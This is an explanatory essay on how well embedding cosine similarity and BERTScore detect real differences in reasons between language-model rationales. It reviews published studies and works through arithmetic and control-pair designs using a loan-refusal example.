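Opposites are the worst case. This fits the formula, because words like "high" and "low" have a high r. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) examined this with single words in language models. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the cosines separated synonyms from opposites slightly at the input layer and not at all in later layers. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still tell them apart. As with a simple "not", the information seems to be present but has little effect on the cosine.

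When roles were exchanged, the encoders chose correctly almost four times in five, which is better than the idealised score of 1.00 would suggest. Their embeddings must therefore contain a good deal of information about who does what. BERTScore seems weaker, with a result of 0.685 on question pairs with swapped words, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

The reassuring results in the last two rows of the table are weak evidence about rationales, because removing an element or using a broader term rarely produces a contradiction. "Her finances are poor", for example, doesn't contradict "Her debt is high". The filter therefore discarded most of the subtle cases and left unusually drastic ones, such as sentences where the removed element was the word "not". Dropping a factor from a rationale would normally leave a sentence compatible with the original.

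Wording affected the results of this test too. Li and colleagues took paraphrases from two collections, one where they share most of their words and another where they share far fewer. On a combined measure where 1 is perfect, the best encoder, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 on the first collection and 0.80 on the second. All-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.90 and 0.69. Rationales from different models are probably more like the second collection.

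*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests four of these edits on newer multilingual encoders, including the Qwen3 and Jina v5 families. It compares each English sentence and its altered version with a translation of the original, using more than 275 languages. An encoder should place the translation closer to the original sentence than to the altered one. The translation shares hardly any words with either English version, so neither has an advantage in wording.

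Negation was the easiest edit to detect on all three datasets. Opposites, exchanged roles and broader terms were harder, with little difference among them. Newer and larger encoders were not better overall. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.80 over the four edits, while LaBSE, a much smaller encoder from 2022, averaged 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. Many of the languages have little text online, so these averages probably understate how well the encoders do in English.

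The two tests disagree most clearly about replacing a term with a broader one, which was the easiest edit to detect in Li and colleagues' test but one of the harder ones in Michail and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that Michail and colleagues used a looser filter, which removed altered sentences that were nearly equivalent to the originals but did not require the rest to contradict them. Their result is therefore a better guide to rationales, where replacing "her debt relative to income" with "her finances" would make the reason too vague for a lender's letter.

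### Does a new noun count for more than a "not"?

In the idealised arithmetic, swapping the main noun lowers the scores more than adding "not" only if the two nouns are dissimilar enough. Adding "not" to A gives a cosine of 0.964, while swapping the factor gives (12 + r)/13, where r is the similarity between the original noun and its replacement. The swap therefore lowers the cosine more only if r is below about 0.53. For BERTScore, the limit is about 0.71, based on the earlier example in which "not" had a best match of 0.4 and F1 was 0.978. By this estimate, replacing "debt" with "signature" would lower the scores more than adding "not", while replacing it with "rent" could easily lower them less.

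The experimental results are mixed, roughly in line with this estimate. In a second test by Hanna and Bojar, BERTScore rejected every translation that gave an ambiguous word the wrong sense, but only 42.9% of those with errors in function words (grammatical words such as "not"). A wrong sense usually produces an unrelated word, so r is low. Some of these categories contained only a handful of examples, and most of the function-word errors were not negations.

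Li and colleagues also report a lower failure rate for nouns replaced with broader terms (8.69%) than for negations (29.17%), so the scores seem to register changed nouns better. But their filter selected the broader terms that changed the meaning most, and the order was reversed with ALEE's looser filter. DEMETR doesn't support the claim about nouns either, because all-mpnet-base-v2's score dropped by 0.12 for a replaced name and 0.14 for a negation.

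So the claim holds at best for a noun far from the original. None of these tests swapped one plausible reason for another within an explanation, which is the case that matters most for comparing rationales. A score that misses N may also miss F.

### Altered numbers

A number is often one token, so changing it has at most the effect of swapping one word. The new number also appears in the same contexts as the old one, which makes r high. Tokenisers split some numbers into several tokens. "1,100" may become "1", "," and "100", so part of a number can stay the same even when its value changes greatly.

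In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions. Each question had two possible answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer gave a price-to-earnings ratio of 220 and the other gave 180. An encoder was correct if the question's embedding was closer to that of the right answer.

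Across all the number formats tested, average accuracy was 0.54, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The encoders built on large language models averaged 0.56 and the smaller ones 0.51. On the original questions, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 0.506. Accuracy also varied with the number format, averaging 0.62 for numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8 but no better than chance for four-digit numbers. Similarity scores might therefore register a change to a debt ratio of 0.4 slightly better than a change to a debt of 3,035 dollars.

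This test requires more than comparing rationales does. In the P/E example, both answers are 20 away from the number in the question, so even a perfect representation of the distance between numbers wouldn't identify the correct one. The encoder also has to represent "above" as a condition that 220 meets. An encoder that fails the test might still register the difference between debts of 45% and 95%.

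A second experiment is closer to comparing rationales. Deng and colleagues wrote one sentence about a shareholder's stake, inserted every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and computed the cosine between neighbouring versions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Almost all the cosines were close to 1. Neighbouring numbers were less similar when embedded without the sentence. Removing most of the context from the financial questions also generally made the encoders more accurate, which suggests that the surrounding text makes embeddings less sensitive to the number.

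Neighbouring numbers can reasonably score close to 1, since a debt of 45% is nearly the same as one of 46%. The experiment doesn't cover large jumps. The size of a jump is also a poor measure of its importance. If the lender's limit is 45%, going from 44% to 46% changes the decision, while going from 46% to 95% doesn't. Even if an encoder represented numbers perfectly, its scores couldn't reflect this limit unless the rationale mentioned it. The exact number matters on its own for some purposes, as with the word counts in Shergadwala's study.

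BERTScore can rate a wrong number above the right one. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched automatically for small edits that BERTScore scores incorrectly. In one translation, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. This example came from a search for such failures, and similar edits did not raise the scores across the whole dataset, so the error is possible but not typical.

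Surrounding text can hide other changes as well as changed numbers. In ALEE, each altered text had only one changed sentence, yet accuracy fell as the texts grew longer. Compared with single sentences, accuracy was 9.4% lower on average for texts of several sentences and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. In a second dataset, it was 16.0% lower for paragraphs than for sentences. This drop would be expected from averaging over tokens, and it suggests that results from single sentences overstate how well the scores work on long rationales.

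### Dropped and added factors

We expect dropping a factor to lower both scores more than swapping one does, because it removes several words at once. But a real rationale can lose a factor without F1 falling, because precision and recall move in opposite directions.

Suppose two rationales have 14 tokens each. Seven tokens in each are about debt and match perfectly. The other seven are about a short time in the job in the first rationale and missed payments in the second, and their best matches average 0.6. If we now delete the part about the job, the remaining seven tokens all match perfectly, so precision rises to 1. The tokens about missed payments have fewer words to match with, so their average falls, say to 0.4:

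| First rationale | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and short time in the job | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Debt only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

F1 has gone up slightly, although the first rationale has lost one of its two reasons. The gap between precision and recall shows the change. When the first rationale is the candidate, high precision and low recall mean the second contains material the first lacks.

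He et al. found this pattern in summaries of news articles. For each of 100 articles, they scored the published summary against ten others written by people. As they cut more off the end of the published summary, recall fell but precision rose, so F1 did not fall. They suspect that the openings of different summaries overlap more than the endings do. Rationales probably often have the same structure, with the most obvious factor first and the factors that vary between runs later. Cutting the end off single-sentence translations did lower the scores, because those texts and their references differed by only a few tokens.

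The opposite pattern appeared when He and colleagues used the entire article as its own summary. Recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177. Baseline rescaling makes negative values possible. F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065, so it did register this change, but the change added far more text than one extra factor would.

They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Giving recall more weight suits summaries, which have a reference, but not two rationales of equal standing. A simple alternative is to report the lower of precision and recall. Like F1, it doesn't depend on which rationale is the candidate, and in the example above it falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The table of token matches then shows whether the poorly matched words name a factor or are only padding.

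Comparing precision with recall doesn't reveal a factor swap. If "rent" replaces "debt", each text has one token with a slightly worse match, so both values fall equally. When one rationale has an extra factor, cosine similarity can't show which one, because it gives only one value for the pair.

### Order of importance and a different conclusion

Swapping "mainly" and "partly" between two factors leaves the explanation with the same words, so the score can register the change only through attention. Attention has to make the vector for "debt" next to "mainly" differ enough from the vector for "debt" next to "partly". Even if it does, most of the token's meaning is unchanged, so the two vectors are still likely to match closely.

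He and colleagues tested a rougher change of order by swapping whole sentences within summaries and longer translations. BERTScore passed, but any fall in its average score as they swapped more sentences was enough to pass, however small. Swapping sentences is also different from changing the weight of a reason. Some models may list their reasons from most to least important without saying so, while others may list them in no particular order. So when a change of order lowers the score, the explanations may or may not actually disagree.

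A different conclusion from the same factors should also be hard to detect, because the evidence usually takes up most of the text. Suppose two 60-word rationales share the same 54 words about the applicant's finances but state their conclusions in six completely different words. Their idealised cosine is 54/60 = 0.90. The actual cosine would probably be higher, because the two conclusions would share a topic. "Refused" and "approved" are also opposites, and encoders missed that kind of replacement most often in the test by Li and colleagues.

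Comparing the verdicts separately would detect a change from "refused" to "approved", but if two models both refused the loan because of high debt, it would miss a disagreement about whether the applicant's lack of a credit card counts against her.

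## What does a single score between two rationales tell you?

A cosine similarity of 0.80 between two rationales has no fixed meaning. The rationales could be paraphrases, cite different factors or, with some encoders, have almost nothing in common. To interpret the score, we need the scores that the same encoder gives to pairs whose relation we already know. Several recent studies draw conclusions from their scores without this information.

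### A high score and a low score

Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, compared explanations from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models explained what 20 pieces of Python code do. They also explained why 20 software requirements count as functional (what a system should do) or non-functional (how it should perform, such as how fast). The prompt gave them the classification, so they agreed on the verdict by design. With a short and a detailed prompt for each task, this made 240 explanations. These are the mean cosines from all-mpnet-base-v2:

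| Models compared | Code, short prompt | Code, detailed prompt | Requirements, short prompt | Requirements, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.816 |

The lowest score for any single pair was 0.609. Andersson and Wang conclude that the explanations are often close in meaning.

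Boustanifar and Mansouri, by contrast, call the similarity of the justifications in their earnings-call study "relatively low", even for sentiment, where it was 0.69.

Both readings are plausible, but neither follows from the numbers alone, since some encoders score random pairs of sentences at about 0.7 and others at almost 0. Random pairs are also too low a baseline, because rationales for the same decision share a topic and a format.

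Andersson and Wang found no accepted threshold for a high or low score, so they interpret each score relative to the range they observed. This shows which explanations are closer to each other than the rest. But the explanations in every pair are about the same item, so the range includes no example of disagreement.

The study's data could have supplied a baseline with almost no extra work. For any two models, one task and one prompt, there are 20 pairs of explanations for the same item and 20 × 19 = 380 pairs for different items. A mean of 0.88 for same-item pairs would be unimpressive if explanations of two unrelated functional requirements also scored about 0.85, but much more meaningful if they scored 0.40.

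They also use significance tests to decide which differences between scores are meaningful. On the code task with the detailed prompt, for example, the Claude and Gemini pair scored significantly lower than either pair that included GPT. These tests can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether it comes from the content of the explanations or their style.

### Similar scores and similar structure

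Andersson and Wang also labelled the structure of 120 of the explanations by hand. They recorded whether each one gave its conclusion first, whether it referred to details of the item, and whether it compared the answer with an alternative.

On the code task, all 60 labelled explanations gave the conclusion first, referred to the code and made no comparison. The mean cosines still varied from 0.868 to 0.917, so something other than these three features must have caused the variation.

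In the requirements task, the number of explanations that compared the two classes rose from 26 of 30 to 30 of 30 with the detailed prompt, while the number that referred to the specific requirement stayed at 25. The explanations therefore became slightly more uniform in structure, but their mean cosine similarity fell from 0.894 to 0.850.

One possible cause is that the models gave more varied reasons. Andersson and Wang point out that a classification can be justified in several ways, such as by what the system does or how a requirement affects users. Another possible cause is that the models gave the same reasons in more varied words. Neither measurement can distinguish between these causes, because the labels describe how an explanation is built but not which reason it gives.

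Ten of the 60 labelled explanations of requirements were "generic", meaning they could mostly be reused for a similar requirement. An example from the labelling guide is "This is non-functional because it is about system quality." Two generic explanations would get a high score without sharing any specific reason. They would also score high against explanations of other requirements, which is another reason to check the mismatched pairs.

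For the earnings calls, Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether the similarity of the justifications helps explain how far apart the models' scores are. They also included characteristics of the firms and texts, along with the measure, industry and quarter. Together, these factors explained only 20% of the variation in disagreement between models, so the similarity of the justifications alone can't explain more than that.

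### Rescaling turns 0.80 into 0.90

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked two chatbots 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, such as whether it can pass to an infant through breastfeeding. Each chatbot answered each question 30 times. The method is the same as for comparing repeated rationales, though these answers aren't rationales for a decision.

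They averaged the cosines between all 435 pairs of answers to a question and converted the average S to

S̃ = (S + 1) / 2

This formula maps the possible range of a cosine, from −1 to 1, onto a range from 0 to 1. It also makes every score below 1 look higher:

| | Published value | Original cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| GPT-5, average | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5, lowest-scoring question | 0.87 | 0.74 |
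| Two embeddings at a right angle | 0.50 | 0 |

The formula (1 + cosine)/2 turns a cosine of 0.80 into 0.90 and halves all differences between scores. This can mislead readers who compare studies. GPT-5's published score of 0.932 is rescaled, so it looks higher than the software study's best mean cosine, 0.919, but on the original scale it is 0.864, which is clearly lower. Both scores come from all-mpnet-base-v2, but the texts and their preparation differ too much for a meaningful comparison even on the same scale.

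Leaving out BERTScore's baseline rescaling likewise makes its scores look higher.

Dalla Pria and colleagues describe both chatbots as "semantically stable" and offer their values as a benchmark range for future models. They repeated the analysis with three other encoders to check that the result didn't depend on the choice of encoder. Agreement between the four encoders on the scores of the 15 questions ranged from moderate to excellent (0.71 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This check is useful, but the encoders could agree even if their scores mainly reflect the topic. Comparing answers to different questions about H5N1 would show how much of the 0.93 comes from the topic alone.

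Text preparation also matters. For their main results, Dalla Pria and colleagues removed stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". Many standard stopword lists include "not" and "no", so this step can delete a negation before the text reaches the encoder. An answer that H5N1 "is transmissible" and one that it "is not transmissible" can then become identical. They also ran the analysis with the stopwords left in, which is safer for rationales.

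The answers were also long. Gemini's averaged 827 tokens when it answered the plain questions, while all-mpnet-base-v2 normally uses only the first 384. Removing stopwords probably doesn't cut a text by half. Unless someone splits such answers into parts, the score mostly reflects how similar their openings are.

### Averaging before comparing

Dalla Pria and colleagues also reworded each question in five ways, for example by asking the chatbot to think step by step or to compare possible explanations. They again collected 30 answers to each version, but this time they averaged the embeddings for each version and computed the cosines between the five averages. GPT-5 scored 0.962 on this test, significantly higher than its 0.932 for repeating the same question. It would be strange for a chatbot to be more consistent when the question changes.

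The averaging probably explains this. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and any two of them have a cosine of c, whether they belong to the same version or not. The cosine between two averages of R embeddings is then

Rc / (1 + (R − 1)c)

because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each answer. GPT-5's original cosine for a repeated question was 0.864. With R = 30, the formula gives 25.92/26.06 = 0.995, or 0.997 after the conversion to S̃. That is the score we would expect if rewording the question made no difference at all. The actual score was lower, so rewording did change the answers somewhat.

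We can also estimate the result of comparing individual answers directly. If the answers to each reworded version were as similar to each other as the answers to the original question, the squared length of each version's average embedding would be 26.06/30 = 0.869. The published score of 0.962 corresponds to a cosine of 0.924 between averages, so the average cosine between individual answers to different versions would be 0.924 × 0.869 = 0.80. This is lower than the average of 0.864 between answers to the original question, which would reverse the finding for GPT-5.

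This estimate assumes that answers to the reworded questions were as alike as answers to the original ones, which they may not have been. Dalla Pria and colleagues warn that averaging can raise the scores and that averaged scores shouldn't be compared with scores from individual pairs, but they make that comparison in their significance test for GPT-5.

It is better to compare individual rationales than group averages. Ten rationales that cite debt and ten that cite rent might have very similar averages, even though no rationale in one group gives the same reason as any in the other.

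### Longer texts may score higher

Most encoders average over tokens, so the same formula gives a rough idea of how length affects the score. Suppose two rationales are about the same applicant and any two of their tokens have a cosine of 0.1. The cosine between the two texts then depends only on their length n:

| Tokens in each text | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.96 |

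The reasons have not changed. The longer texts score higher only because averaging more tokens removes more of what is specific to each text. This effect is probably weaker in real encoders, which are trained on texts of various lengths.

In the software study, Andersson and Wang found that the detailed prompt lengthened the code explanations from an average of about 139 words to 174, and their mean cosine rose from 0.888 to 0.905. The explanations of requirements stayed at about 108 words, and their mean cosine fell. This is consistent with longer explanations scoring higher, but the detailed prompt also specified which points to cover in the code explanations, and that alone could have raised their cosine.

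Differences in length don't explain the scores well either. With the detailed prompt, the code explanations from Claude and Gemini were the closest in average length, at 162 and 167 words, but had the lowest mean cosine of the three pairings. It is still sensible to compare scores only between rationales of similar length.

### Building control pairs

A control pair is a pair of texts whose correct relation we know. Scoring control pairs with the same encoder and settings used for a particular set of rationales shows what a value means for that set. A researcher checking whether a lender's rationales agree would need three kinds of control pair.

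The floor can be estimated by pairing rationales for different refused applicants, using the same models and the same prompt so that the rationales share the verdict, format and general topic. Someone has to check that the two applicants in each pair were refused for different reasons. If both had too much debt, for example, their rationales would rightly score high.

Scoring each rationale against a paraphrase of it gives the ceiling. A language model can write the paraphrases, but a person should confirm that each one keeps the original's factors, polarity and hedges. Identical copies always score 1, so they are no use as a ceiling.

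The third kind contains pairs that should fail because the reason has changed. It is tempting to make them by adding "not" to a rationale or swapping one word. These small edits do show whether a score can register a change at all, but their shared wording gives them an advantage over the paraphrases. It is fairer to edit the paraphrase instead. Here is how that works for rationale A, "The application was refused because the applicant's debt is high relative to income":

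| Compared with A | Text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "We turned her down since too much of her pay already goes on repaying loans." |
| Negated | "We turned her down, but not over how much of her pay already goes on repaying loans." |
| Hedged | "We turned her down, perhaps since too much of her pay already goes on repaying loans." |
| Factor swapped | "We turned her down since too much of her pay already goes on rent." |

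None of the four texts shares a word with A, so word overlap doesn't favor any of them. If the paraphrase doesn't score clearly higher than the other three, you can't use the encoder's scores to tell whether two differently worded rationales give the same reason.

The hedged pairs belong in this group only if the researcher counts a hedge as a disagreement. Otherwise they belong with the ceiling.

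### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose the researcher scores five pairs of each kind. All the numbers here are invented, and a real study would need many more pairs:

| Pairs | Scores | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicants (floor) | 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Checked paraphrases (ceiling) | 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.87, 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Negated | 0.73, 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.84 |
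| Hedged | 0.75, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Factor swapped | 0.72, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85, 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Observed rationales | 0.76, 0.79, 0.82, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.82 |

The observed median is (0.82 − 0.66)/(0.83 − 0.66) = 94% of the way from the floor, set by unrelated cases, to the ceiling, set by paraphrases. Rationales with a swapped factor are 88% of the way, and those with a denied reason score above the ceiling. The result therefore looks excellent only when it is compared with the floor and ceiling alone.

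The researcher can measure the overlap by taking every combination of one paraphrase score and one score from another group, and counting how often the paraphrase is higher. A result of 1 means that the groups are completely separate, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Each group has five scores, so there are 25 combinations:

| Paraphrases against | Paraphrase is higher | Share |
|---|---|---|
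| Different applicants | 24 of 25 | 0.96 |
| Factor swapped | 15 of 25 | 0.60 |
| Hedged | 14 of 25 | 0.56 |
| Negated | 12 of 25 | 0.48 |

In this example, the score works very well for identifying rationales about the same applicant but is nearly useless for checking whether they give the same reason. The observed scores could occur if all the rationales agreed, or if half cited debt and half cited rent. The researcher should report both facts, along with the encoder and any rescaling.

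Real results could be better. If an encoder separated the paraphrases from all the edited versions, a high score would be good evidence that the reasons agree. The outcome applies only to the kind of rationale tested. Good separation on one-sentence loan refusals does not guarantee good separation on 300-word medical explanations.

The average over many pairs can hide a disagreement even when the individual scores reflect it. Suppose that pairs with the same reason score 0.86 and pairs with different reasons score 0.82. If ten rationales all cite debt, the average over the 45 pairs is 0.86. If five cite debt and five cite rent, 20 pairs score 0.86 and 25 score 0.82, so the average is 0.84, only about 0.02 lower. The researcher should therefore look at the individual scores as well.

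The 45 pairs also aren't independent, because each rationale appears in nine of them. One oddly worded rationale can lower nine scores. Resampling whole cases therefore gives a better estimate of the uncertainty than resampling individual pairs. Dalla Pria and colleagues, for example, resampled their 15 questions.

### Fixed thresholds

Some studies use a fixed cosine as a cut-off. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) tested whether seven language models still answered correctly after small changes that should preserve a question's meaning. One kind of change replaced a word with a synonym. A program computed the synonym's cosine using word vectors from spaCy, a common language-processing library, and accepted the replacement only if the cosine was above 0.85.

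A cosine threshold of 0.85 is strict for comparing two single words, but it would exclude almost nothing when comparing two whole questions, since even a seven-word question with one word swapped has an idealised cosine of 6/7 ≈ 0.857 with the original. In Şenol and colleagues' study, two people also checked a sample of the changed questions. Their judgements agreed closely, which supports the method better than the threshold does.

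Control pairs let a researcher choose a threshold for a particular encoder and set of rationales. If pairs in the invented example pass by scoring above 0.80, no floor pair passes, but three of the five paraphrases and three of the five pairs with a swapped factor do. Passing is therefore no evidence that the reasons match. If 80% of the observed pairs gave the same reason, 80% of the passing pairs would too.

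Even a good threshold depends on how common agreement is. Suppose another encoder passes 90% of the pairs with the same reason and 30% of those with a different one:

| Pairs that really give the same reason | Share of passing pairs that give the same reason |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06) = 92% |
| 20% | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) = 43% |

A pass from this encoder is quite reliable when the models usually agree, but most passes are mistakes when the models usually disagree. A threshold that worked well in one study can therefore fail in another, even with the same encoder and similar texts.

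### Can a rationale find its counterpart?

Another approach, which needs no threshold, is to check whether a text is closer to its counterpart than to other texts. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used it to compare the reasons chatbots gave for their judgments. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations judged the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. They gave each action or reform a score and a reason of at most 100 characters.

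To compare two chatbots on one presidential action, Vasilyev averaged the embeddings of the first chatbot's 30 comments on it from one daily run. He then took the second chatbot's 1,200 comments from the other run, 30 on each of 40 actions, and ranked them by their cosine similarity to this average. If the two chatbots give similar comments, the second chatbot's 30 comments on the same action should rank at the top.

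Average precision summarises the ranking by taking, at each correct comment, the share of comments up to that point that are correct, and then averaging these shares. If there are two correct comments and they rank first and fourth, the result is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives about 1/40 = 0.025 for the actions and 1/15 = 0.067 for the reforms.

Vasilyev used three encoders and a measure of word overlap, which compares how often each content word appears:

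| Comments from another chatbot | Actions | Reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random ranking | 0.025 | 0.067 |

When the two sets of comments came from the same chatbot, the averages were between 0.92 and 0.95. This design therefore has a lower reference point in the random ranking and an upper one in another run of the same chatbot. Rescaling the scores with (S + 1)/2 has no effect on the result, because it leaves the order of the comments unchanged. An encoder that gives every pair a high cosine is also much less of a problem, since only the differences between cosines affect the ranking.

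The averages between chatbots slightly overstate how well different chatbots agree, because three of the five configurations were Claude models. Two of those were the same model with different effort settings, and they matched each other's comments almost perfectly. The weakest pairings scored 0.54 to 0.66.

The larger limitation is that a comment can match its counterpart on topic alone. Vasilyev acknowledges that part of the success comes from words that every chatbot uses for a given item. Word overlap did as well as embeddings, or nearly as well, on the actions and better on the reforms. He suggests that comments on different reforms share a vocabulary of growth and institutions, which embeddings treat as similar in meaning, while word overlap still picks up the specific terms.

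A correct match doesn't require agreement either. The chatbots were divided over the expansion of parole and asylum admissions, which got a positive score in 54% of responses and a negative one in 29%. A comment praising this policy and one condemning it both count as correct matches because they are about the same action. The results show that the comments are specific to each action, not that the chatbots give the same reasons.

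For rationales, the choice of texts to rank largely determines what such a test measures. Suppose a researcher uses A to search for its paraphrase P among rationales for 40 other applicants. If the encoder recognises the topic and the details of the case, P might well come first, giving an average precision of 1. Suppose the researcher instead ranks P against the negation N, the hedge H and the factor swap F. P could easily come last because the other three share most of their words with A. The average precision would then be 1/4 = 0.25, even though the encoder and the cosine between A and P are the same in both tests.

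## How well do the scores match human and model judgements?

Control pairs test a score on texts whose relation the researcher already knows. Researchers can also take texts from real use, ask people or a language model to judge them, and check whether the score agrees. For explanations and similar texts, the results range from 84% agreement to a correlation of 0.06. These results are not directly comparable because the judges were answering different questions.

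### Quality, meaning and reasons

Some researchers ask judges whether an explanation is good, and compare the answer with its similarity to a reference that a person wrote. Others ask whether two texts have the same meaning. Only a few ask whether two texts give the same reasons. The answers can differ, as some variations on rationale A (debt is high relative to income) show:

| Compared with A | Is it a good explanation? | Same meaning as A? | Same reason as A? |
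|---|---|---|---|
| F (rent), when the lender refused over both debt and rent | Yes | No | No |
| A plus a sentence on how to appeal | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A copy of A, when the applicant has no debt | No | Yes | Yes |

Each pair of explanations gets a single similarity score, so the score can't match all three columns. Only the last column matters for comparing rationales. Some studies don't address any of these questions. Andersson and Wang, for example, compared the scores with labels of how each explanation was structured.

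### What speaks for the scores

An encoder can score a few hundred pairs of texts in seconds, but human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. For *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had five law students compare 297 insurance clauses with simplified versions. Each student needed up to 30 hours, and the annotation budget was 5,000 US dollars, or about 17 dollars a pair.

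The same encoder with the same settings also gives a pair the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The law students, who rated each pair from 1 to 10, agreed on the exact rating only 26% of the time.

Some of the best evidence that the scores contain useful information comes from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (a different group from the one behind *The Geometry of Reasoning*). They trained language models on maths problems without giving them the correct answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem and gets a reward for agreeing with the majority answer, plus a bonus if its reasoning is unlike the other solutions. The bonus depends on

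u = 1 − (s̄ + m)/2

where s̄ is a solution's average cosine with the others in its group (those that gave the majority answer, or those that didn't) and m is its highest cosine with any other solution. If s̄ is 0.8 and m is 0.9, then u is 0.15.

This requires comparing every pair among dozens of solutions at every training step, which people could not do. Computing the scores took around 100 seconds a step, a small part of the total time. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the bonus raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct from 27.0% to 43.2%, or to 39.7% with an encoder from OpenAI instead of Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The comparison was with no bonus, so a simpler measure such as word overlap might have helped too.

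Zhou and colleagues then checked the cosines against judgements from DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model unrelated to the encoder. For each of 60 competition problems, they sampled pairs of solutions from the most similar third and the least similar third of all pairs. The model classified whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach. It labelled 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs the same and 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs different, so its labels matched the cosines on 83.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

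This is a good result. The thirds came from within each problem, which made the test harder because the encoder couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

### Are different solutions rarely scored as similar?

The 90.6% reported by Zhou and colleagues shows that pairs with low similarity rarely share an approach. This doesn't support their conclusion that the encoder rarely treats two distinct solutions as similar. Testing that would require measuring how often the pairs that the judge called different score high.

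All the published percentages, including a breakdown by length, fit three pairs of each kind per problem, or 180 of each in total. If that is right, the counts are:

| | Judge: same approach | Judge: different approach |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity | 139 | 41 |
| Low similarity | 17 | 163 |

The judge called 204 pairs different, and 41 of them (20%) were in the high-similarity group. Of the 156 pairs it called the same, 17 (11%) were in the low-similarity group. High similarity between explanations judged different, which Zhou and colleagues describe as rare, was therefore about twice as common as low similarity between explanations judged the same.

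The test also left out the middle third, where the cosine is least informative. If the judge agreed with a threshold in the middle of the range on half of those pairs, overall agreement would be (83.9 + 83.9 + 50)/3 = 72.6%. The 50% is a guess, but anyone who scores all the pairs of rationales has to include the middle ones.

Some of the pairs may also have been easy to separate because the solutions reached different answers. The description of the test doesn't restrict it to pairs with the same answer. In a separate example with eight solutions to one problem, the six that answered 19 were very similar to each other, and the two with other answers stood apart. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder captures the logic, but it could also reflect the different answers the solutions were working towards, and rationales for one verdict don't differ in this way.

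In another of their experiments, they looked only at pairs in which both solutions were correct. A different judge model found different approaches in 11% to 22% of those pairs, compared with 57% in the test of the cosines. Different answers probably contributed to this gap, though the experiments also used different training data and sampled pairs differently.

Agreement was also higher for problems with longer solutions, at 92.2% for solutions over 6,000 tokens and 75.0% for those under 3,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest that longer solutions give the encoder more structure to use. Alternatively, problems with long solutions may be harder and lead to more varied failures, which are easier to tell apart. Most rationales are closer in length to the solutions in the shortest group, where the judge called a third of the high-similarity pairs different.

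Finally, the judge was a language model. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) found that ChatGPT's ratings of explanations for informativeness and clarity correlated positively with people's ratings on three datasets, though less well for explanations of hate speech. This gives some support for using model judges, but rating one explanation is a different task from deciding whether two share an approach.

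### What rewording does to the cosine

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether rewording alone makes a solution look new. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 300 solutions, keeping every step of the reasoning but polishing the language and notation. The average cosine similarity between a solution and its rewrite was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. They conclude that the score reflects the structure of the reasoning, not its wording or notation.

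The comparison looks different if we include an unchanged copy, which has a cosine of 1:

| Compared with the original | Cosine | Drop from an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.000 | |
| Same steps, polished wording | 0.834 | 0.166 |
| Another solution to the problem | 0.681 | 0.319 |

Polishing the wording lowers the cosine about half as much as a whole new solution does, so the cosine responds to both the reasoning and the wording. The rewrites were fairly gentle, since the model had to keep every step. Two models that explain a decision independently will often differ more in wording than this, even if they give the same reason.

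### Ratings of explanation quality

The correlations are lower in studies that ask whether an explanation is good. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) tested models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. Three people rated whether each explanation justified the answer, on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes". The study excluded a rating if the person had answered the question about the image wrongly. For 3,566 explanations, it compared the ratings with ten automatic metrics, which measured similarity to an explanation written by a person.

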